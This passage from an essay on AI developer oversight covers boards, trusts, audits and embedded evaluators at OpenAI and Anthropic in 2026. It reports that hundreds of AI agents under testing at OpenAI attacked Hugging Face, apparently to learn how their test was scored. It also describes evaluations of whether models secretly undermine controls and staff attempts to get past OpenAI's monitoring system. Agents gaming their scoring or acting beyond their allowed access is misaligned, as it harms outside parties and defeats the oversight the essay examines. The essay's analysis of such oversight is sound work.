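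The appointment of Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, may help. He joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026, according to a Ukrainian-language report, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). Christiano said at the time that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. Many of OpenAI's researchers know his work, so his resigning in protest would embarrass the company. That gives him some informal power on top of the committee's formal authority.

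The agreements also required OpenAI to have, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano could fill that role if he stays off the company's board.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a more basic problem, because it happened while OpenAI was testing models and a power to halt releases could not have prevented it. The committee can also review how OpenAI develops models, but only if somebody tells it what is happening. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity by AI agents with the tests on 27 June and decided they did not need to stop. They resumed testing on 7 July after fixing a server the agents had crashed. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these events before the attack. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

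We also do not know whether the committee had any part in cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* does not mention the committee.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lets outsiders elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. It has this power through a single special share, which it cannot sell and which pays it nothing. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In October 2026 they added Chris Stubbs, an astrophysicist at Harvard (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

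In practice, the trust has not always had a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, described the board as it stood in early October. The trust could elect four of the seven directors but had filled only three of these seats. Shareholders had elected the other three directors, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. If the six directors had split evenly, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote. The trust could have changed this by filling the empty seat.

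Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that, under a new arrangement described in the filing for the sale, the company's seven co-founders will decide by majority how to cast 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. They will be able to use those votes to elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. This should protect the company from investors who care only about profit, but it also gives the founders a great deal of power.

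The founders may also have some influence over whether the trust has a board majority. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of press coverage, reports that the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal. If this is accurate, the trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own.

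Stock exchange rules normally require a nominating committee to be independent of management. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over its board, and it is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's formal power has therefore made it easier for an executive to help choose directors.

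The trust has no direct power to stop a model or dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to act through the directors it has elected, by persuading or replacing them. Two of those directors make up the board's safety and risk committee. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would receive notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. The trust's governing agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what other information the trust receives.

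The trust has so far used its power only to appoint directors, according to the available record. These appointments may matter a great deal, since a director who takes safety seriously can influence many decisions without outsiders noticing. But they do not show what would happen if the trust and the founders disagreed. If directors tried to dismiss Amodei, most of the staff might want to follow him, as happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

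Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' agreement. This gives the company a way to deal with trustees who behave badly, but the trustees could also lose their powers in the kind of dispute where they most need them.

### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

Few developers have a body like OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust, but many publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of these against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

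The median score for governance, which includes oversight by the board, was 20 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance criterion would have scored 75 percent, so most companies could improve a lot on governance by copying what other developers had already promised to do. Matching the best on every criterion for analysing and evaluating risks would have earned only 39 percent.

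Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard for a board or anyone else to show that the company has broken a promise.

The scores measure what companies have written down, not what they do. A careless company that makes detailed promises and ignores them could outscore a careful one with a short policy. Companies mostly get credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality, and the scoring is partly subjective.

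Some of the documents have also changed or become outdated since the assessment came out in December 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with a California law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the new framework only allows for their input. The Preparedness Framework remains in force, but it dates from April 2025 and does not mention the safety committee's power to stop a release. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would update the Preparedness Framework.

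The California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. This makes companies formally accountable for promises that used to be voluntary, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. A board that judges management by the framework may then have fewer or weaker commitments to enforce.

### Auditing the safety process

A board also needs to know whether managers follow their own policies. In most large companies, this is partly the job of internal auditors, who report directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider how this could work at AI developers.

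A safety team runs safety tests, while an audit department checks whether the company followed its own rules for them. For example, if company policy requires a senior official to approve the test results before any release, an auditor might take the last ten releases and check whether the official approved the results in time and whether anyone overruled him.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit. At the model level, auditors check whether tests for dangerous abilities are reliable. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date quickly, and the work needs scarce specialists and can delay a release. At the level of the surrounding systems, auditors check, for example, who can access an unreleased model and whether monitoring would detect misuse. At the governance level, they check who makes decisions and how warnings reach the board. Governance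 audits are the cheapest and stay useful longest, but they can miss a dangerous model that has passed all the correct procedures.

The company also has to decide how often to audit. The paper cites an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days. At that rate, about three would come out between annual audits. More frequent audits would be more useful but would take up more of the safety team's time.

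Auditors can be employees, outsiders or a mix of the two. Outsiders are more independent, but a company may be reluctant to show them its most sensitive information. The paper favours a mixed arrangement, in which an internal head of audit can see everything and outside specialists see what they need for each task.

Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice already have a reason to consider internal audit. The code's eighth commitment requires them to make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage severe risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Each developer can choose who does this work, so internal audit is one way to comply.

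The paper is a set of proposals, and there is little evidence yet on how internal audit works at AI developers. Evidence from banks suggests that reporting to the board can help, but only if the directors want to hear about risks. Jonas Schuett warns in an earlier paper, which Gomez and colleagues cite, that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies that their founders still run.

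Even so, audit could address the gap that the attack on Hugging Face exposed. Before the tests began, an auditor at OpenAI could have asked who would decide whether to stop them if agents misbehaved, and at what point the safety committee would hear about it. To answer those questions, the auditor would have needed to interview staff and read records of earlier incidents, but would not have needed access to the models.

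## Do outside evaluators working inside AI developers change the picture?

Part-time directors and internal auditors learn about a company's models mostly from its own staff, whereas outside evaluators can test the models themselves. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of abilities such as deception and hacking. Evaluators who test a model shortly before release can see how it responds to their tests, but not how the company trained it, how it behaved when used inside the company, or whether managers followed their own rules.

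In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The promise mainly concerns what evaluators can see, and the companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about how much of that the evaluators could publish.

### Six days inside OpenAI

A review of the July attack on Hugging Face, published a month before these promises, gives some idea of what evaluators can learn inside a company. Two nonprofits conducted the review: METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of them. Reuters reports that their researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They worked partly from transcripts of the agents' activity. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them a more complete set, but only on the last visit.

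METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

Outsiders would have struggled to establish this without the transcripts. But if the researchers had left after two days as planned, they would have based their conclusions on an incomplete record. Even on the last visit, they had to rely on OpenAI to tell them whether anything was still missing.

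OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report and commented on the draft. METR and Redwood said that they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response, and had otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

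METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its work, although developers give it access to models and free tokens (in effect, credit for using them), according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Gujarat's auditors went easy on factories because they wanted more business. METR and Redwood had a milder version of the same problem, because they wanted developers to keep letting evaluators in. Refusing payment therefore removes only part of the pressure to go easy on developers.

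The report was about the agents' behaviour, not about whether OpenAI's staff should have resumed testing on 7 July after noticing suspicious activity. A reviewer who arrives after an attack also cannot prevent it, whereas one already working inside OpenAI in late June might have asked why the tests were continuing.

### The September promises

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the Hugging Face attack and called for slower development. He promised evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems", as quoted in The Guardian's *We must slow the pace*. This access could let them check whether Anthropic followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing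 what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlighted this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

Sam Altman called independent evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and wrote that OpenAI would do the same.

Both companies promised evaluators some freedom to publish. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reports, and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". OpenAI also wanted the two sides to agree on scope and access before testing, to disclose methods and conflicts of interest, and to let the company protect sensitive information. Agreeing on the scope beforehand gives a company much more control than it would have over an evaluator who could look wherever an employee could.

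On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. The companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord does not explain how these reviews should work, so a company could satisfy it with far less than Amodei had promised.

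These promises also left open who would pay, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out.

Evaluators published a letter asking, at a minimum, for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Evaluators have also argued in an open letter that whoever assesses a developer from inside should have no other significant business with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

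### Anthropic's first choice was a business partner

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator does not meet that last condition. On 18 September the company chose Accenture, a large consulting firm. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty will evaluate models, try to make them misbehave and test the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

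Accenture also helps other businesses to use AI, and has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership that began in December 2025. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published a month after choosing Accenture as an evaluator, says that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, but a damning report on Anthropic's models could still hurt Accenture's sales.

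*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would bring the arrangement closer to the Gujarat experiment, but a strict evaluator could still lose work if developers kept choosing their own evaluators.

Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, Tom's Guide reports.

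### The argument over publication

In mid-October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said both companies still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

The companies feared that evaluators would take their secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators as they worked. Another would have barred evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Either could prevent leaks, but staff might be less frank with an evaluator if a colleague was listening. The ban would make it harder to compare companies, in a field with few experienced evaluators.

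Evaluators have their own ways to protect secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes sorting information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", and limiting who knows what.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Its practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

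These replies leave a difficult problem, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, the methods that speed up a company's research are valuable to its competitors, but an outsider may need to know about them to judge how quickly the risks are growing. Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind developers already use, that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under such a contract, a company that defines confidential information broadly enough can use its right to redact much like a veto.

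### Three levels of access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given METR the kind of access Amodei had promised. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

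Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these in public without revealing what they cover.

Other evaluators get less, under a system with three levels.

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve it | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None announced |
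| Third | Like an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic did not publicly assign Faculty a level, but said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. So the evaluator that Anthropic pays has less freedom to publish than METR, which it does not pay.

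It makes sense to give a new evaluator less access at first, since it may not yet know how to protect secrets or interpret what it sees. But Anthropic also decides which evaluators get more access later. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio has a reason to please Anthropic during that review.

According to Tom's Hardware's French-language report *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, Anthropic's leaders compare the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside banks. But bank examiners work for an authority that can penalise the bank, and no such authority backs METR.

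### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

METR's first major report after the pledges came out on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to deal with new risks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the work had begun before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it. The report is still useful evidence of how much an evaluator with deep access can tell the public.

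Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that their evidence included informal staff polls and unreleased Anthropic models.

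METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it.

It also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

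The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and Anthropic had written privately that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader of the public version would have thought the company more confident than it was, and only someone who saw both versions could have discovered this. METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration overall.

The finding mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

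Outsiders cannot easily check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose the redactions and explain which conclusions relied on the missing evidence. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

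McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that publishing the causes of the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would help other developers go faster, and so increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, and it would apply to a careful company as much as to a secretive one. But Anthropic decided how far the redactions should go and benefited commercially from them. They would be easier to trust if a second evaluator could read the full evidence and confirm that each redaction was necessary.

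### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research at length. OpenAI says the evaluators will get some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

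| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
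| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.)

Apollo's team of six will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine OpenAI's controls, that demanding tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo plans to publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

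The rule on staff interviews is stricter. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the system's records show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the records are missing and OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it is most restrictive when an employee is the only source.

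METR can set its own priorities within the training run and look at checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and reports from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR proposed, a broad survey of cases of unintended model behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as its example. OpenAI had allowed one such analysis in the summer, but the November agreement did not make these analyses routine.

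OpenAI has let outsiders test its monitoring system too. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to get past it and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed to a broader test, but have not settled its scope.

Transluce's work may become more useful for judging OpenAI's managers. The two organisations plan to follow the first six weeks with about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would get information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. Goodfire seems closer to a technical contractor than a reviewer. The blog cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Its refusal suggests that it values its independence, but the possibility of a sale would make it awkward for Goodfire to criticise OpenAI.

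### Do the pilots keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz thinks outside evaluators do not change the picture. He points out that they are there only briefly, cannot use Slack, the staff messaging system, and can talk only to some people. None of the four projects is primarily a check on whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first purpose Amodei gave for embedded evaluators. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy campaign group, called METR's part extremely narrow, though he thought the four projects were a reasonable first step.

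OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. It says it consulted the evaluators about its procedures, which have to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and independence. It also says there are no agreed standards yet for this kind of work. It presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which is plausible because the accord requires so little. But the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September.

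The critics are right about the wording of that pledge. An employee does not normally have to agree in advance on which training run to look at, or leave after six weeks. The pilots still let outsiders examine unreleased models and training records, which is more access than many evaluators have had before. Whether OpenAI has abandoned the original promise will be clearer once the first agreements end and it has to decide what to offer next.

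### The three dismissals

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's review of the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson said they had been "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

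Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. He feared that OpenAI would "cut corners on safety behind closed doors". OpenAI disputed his account, saying that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

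Both explanations may be partly true, because an employee who tells an evaluator about a danger can also break a confidentiality rule. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed.

The dismissals may discourage other staff in either case. An embedded evaluator at a large company needs employees to say which of thousands of records are worth reading. Employees who do not know how much they can safely share will find it easiest to share nothing. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's leaders have encouraged staff to work directly with METR, but a written rule that nobody will lose their job for answering an evaluator's questions would protect staff better.

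All three dismissed researchers later criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge, thezvi reports. Balesni said that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised it.

### How much hold do the evaluators have?

Developers' executives have some reason to want the evaluators' good opinion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the same practice when candidates told them this. He is describing his own company, but his account suggests how a critical report could hurt recruitment even if customers never read it. METR and Apollo probably have the most influence of this kind,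 because many of the researchers whom developers want to hire know their work. Faculty's opinion may matter more to Accenture's business customers, and Goodfire's to the OpenAI researchers it is helping.

The evaluators also need to stay on good terms with the developers. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Short contracts increase this dependence. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 and METR is still negotiating its second assessment there, so both could lose future access if they annoy the company now. METR is in a stronger position at Anthropic, where Amodei promised permanent access, though Anthropic could presumably still end the arrangement.

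None of these arrangements is encompassing. Accenture knows what businesses want from AI, and SecureBio considers a danger that could affect almost anyone, but the people at risk cannot join either organisation or choose who runs it. METR gets its money from individuals, charitable foundations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, so it does not depend on AI companies, but it does not answer to the public either. Anthropic has also held early talks with Hugging Face. Another developer's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so bringing it in would at least give one victim of such an incident a role in preventing others.

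METR can see far more at Anthropic than any of the evaluators can at OpenAI. Its continuous access also covers the testing stage, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened at OpenAI. METR had already moved away from testing one model at a time. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside several companies could start operating without permission. METR designed that exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not anyone was about to release a model.

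But even complete access would not make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the paper on designing ethics boards, said that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. An evaluator with an employee's access may also share employees' blind spots, as NASA's outside panel shared those of the shuttle's engineers.

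Embedded evaluators differ in how freely they can share their findings. METR can take its conclusions about Anthropic directly to the public, Apollo can publish its conclusions about OpenAI after redactions, and SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evidence too sensitive to publish could instead go in full to OpenAI's safety committee or to the directors Anthropic's trust elects. Both already handle company secrets and, unlike the evaluators, have formal power to act.

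If a developer ignores the evaluators, they can publish what their contracts allow, object to redactions or leave. None of the announced terms lets them stop a training run or a release. Anthropic did respond to METR's November report. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy, and take new steps on safety and security. METR could not force Anthropic to do either, and Anthropic will decide for itself whether it has crossed the threshold.

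In his November essay, Amodei proposes writing embedded evaluators into US law. That could stop a developer from dismissing its evaluators when it dislikes their findings.

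## Does a damaged reputation cost an AI developer anything?

Evaluators who find a problem at an AI developer depend mainly on publicity until a law protects them. Bad publicity restrains the company's leaders only if customers, investors, employees or governments act on it. All four had reasons to act in 2026, but there is little evidence that any developer lost much money over safety concerns.

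### Customers who deleted ChatGPT

The clearest measurements of customer backlash concern a military contract rather than a safety failure. At the end of February 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its limits on military use of its AI model, Claude, and OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon instead. On Saturday 28 February, 295 percent more people in the United States uninstalled the ChatGPT app than the day before, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower (2026). From then until 3 March, average daily uninstalls were 200 percent higher than over the previous 30 days.

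eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that new downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13 percent on the Saturday and a further 5 percent on the Sunday. Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the US, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

We cannot tell from these percentages how many customers OpenAI lost. If 1,000 people normally removed the app each day, a rise of 295 percent would mean 3,950 removals a day. Mint's *Mass exodus looms for OpenAI* reports that a boycott website claimed more than 2.5 million people had pledged to stop using ChatGPT. But ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users in December 2025, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. Even if everyone had kept the pledge, OpenAI would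 have lost about 0.3 percent of those weekly users.

Sam Altman still reacted within days. He said that OpenAI should not have rushed the deal, which had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and that he would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. Customers may not have been his only concern, because some of his staff objected too. Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* reports that Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote publicly that he did not think the deal was worth it.

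The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much more serious safety failure, but it did not lead to any known exodus of customers. Most ChatGPT users had no direct experience of the attack, and the main victim was another company. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face demanded $100 million worth of computing power and the agents' full activity records, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes* (Marcus, 2026) quotes OpenAI's disclosure in September that it had notified "dozens of third parties" about possible harm from its models. Any of them might seek compensation, but that possibility alone does not show that OpenAI has lost money.

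OpenAI's revenue appears to have kept growing. Axios reported in September 2026 that the company's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*), compared with just over $40 billion in a mid-August report. The later figure comes from unnamed sources, and the two may not be comparable.

Growth this fast could hide a loss. Suppose OpenAI's revenue grew by 45 percent over some period but would have grown by 50 percent without the attack. The attack would have cost it a lot of money, even though revenue still reached a record. To detect the loss, a researcher would need to compare how sales changed among customers who had heard about the attack and those who had not.

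### Investors and governments

Investors do not seem to have been put off either. In late September, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The deal was not complete, and investors may have privately asked for a lower price or better safeguards. But OpenAI probably would not have sought such a large increase if it had badly frightened its investors.

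Investors' reactions will be easier to measure once developers sell shares to the public, as Anthropic plans to. A listed company's share price can fall within minutes of bad news, whereas a private company may go months without a new valuation.

Governments can impose larger costs, but not always for carelessness. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it kept its safeguards. That decision raised its standing with many customers and lowered it with the government, a conflict between audiences that Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A safety team that argued for such limits would have to convince managers that the customers were worth more than the contract.

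The attack on Hugging Face also led Senator Josh Hawley to open an inquiry into OpenAI. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that the agency was investigating several AI developers. But Axios reported that the FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it is not evidence that OpenAI lost the government's trust because of the attack. An investigation takes up managers' time and may lead to a penalty, but many end without one.

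### Pacing the Frontier

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, more than 1,000 employees of AI developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results if AI companies automate AI research, which the companies believe they could soon do. Because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

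As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the employees who signed the letter asked for the ability to slow down later and did not ask any employer to change what it is doing now. CNN's headline overstated this by saying that they wanted a slowdown. People who disagreed about whether a slowdown was already necessary could all sign the letter. The signatories came from nearly a dozen companies, with 1,171 listed in one copy and 1,224 in a later count.

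Many of the letter's signatories were senior, including Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing AI development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Anthropic welcomed the letter and Meta declined to comment. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

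The letter's friendly reception makes it weak evidence that employees can restrain their leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive also signed, so junior staff had little to fear from signing. Nobody threatened to resign or stop work. Anthropic had also said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause dangerous work, so the company did not need persuading.

The letter may have mattered more for what employees learned about one another. John Schulman, who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and is now at Thinking Machines, another AI company, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Tsai thought a group needed common knowledge to reward or shame its members. A researcher worried about the pace of development can now see that the chief scientists of competing companies have publicly said they worry too. If one of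 those companies later refuses to take part in a scheme to slow down, its staff can point to their own leaders' signatures when they object.

### Do leaders need their staff's respect most?

Employees probably have more influence over an AI developer's leaders than customers do. Skilled researchers are scarce, they know what happens inside the company, and they can leave for a competitor, as Jan Leike did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

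But employees do not always use this influence to make a company more careful. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used it to bring Altman back. Many employees own shares, so they benefit when a new model sells well. When a few people leave over safety, the company can usually replace them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before some of his shares had vested, so he may have lost more by leaving than Anthropic did.

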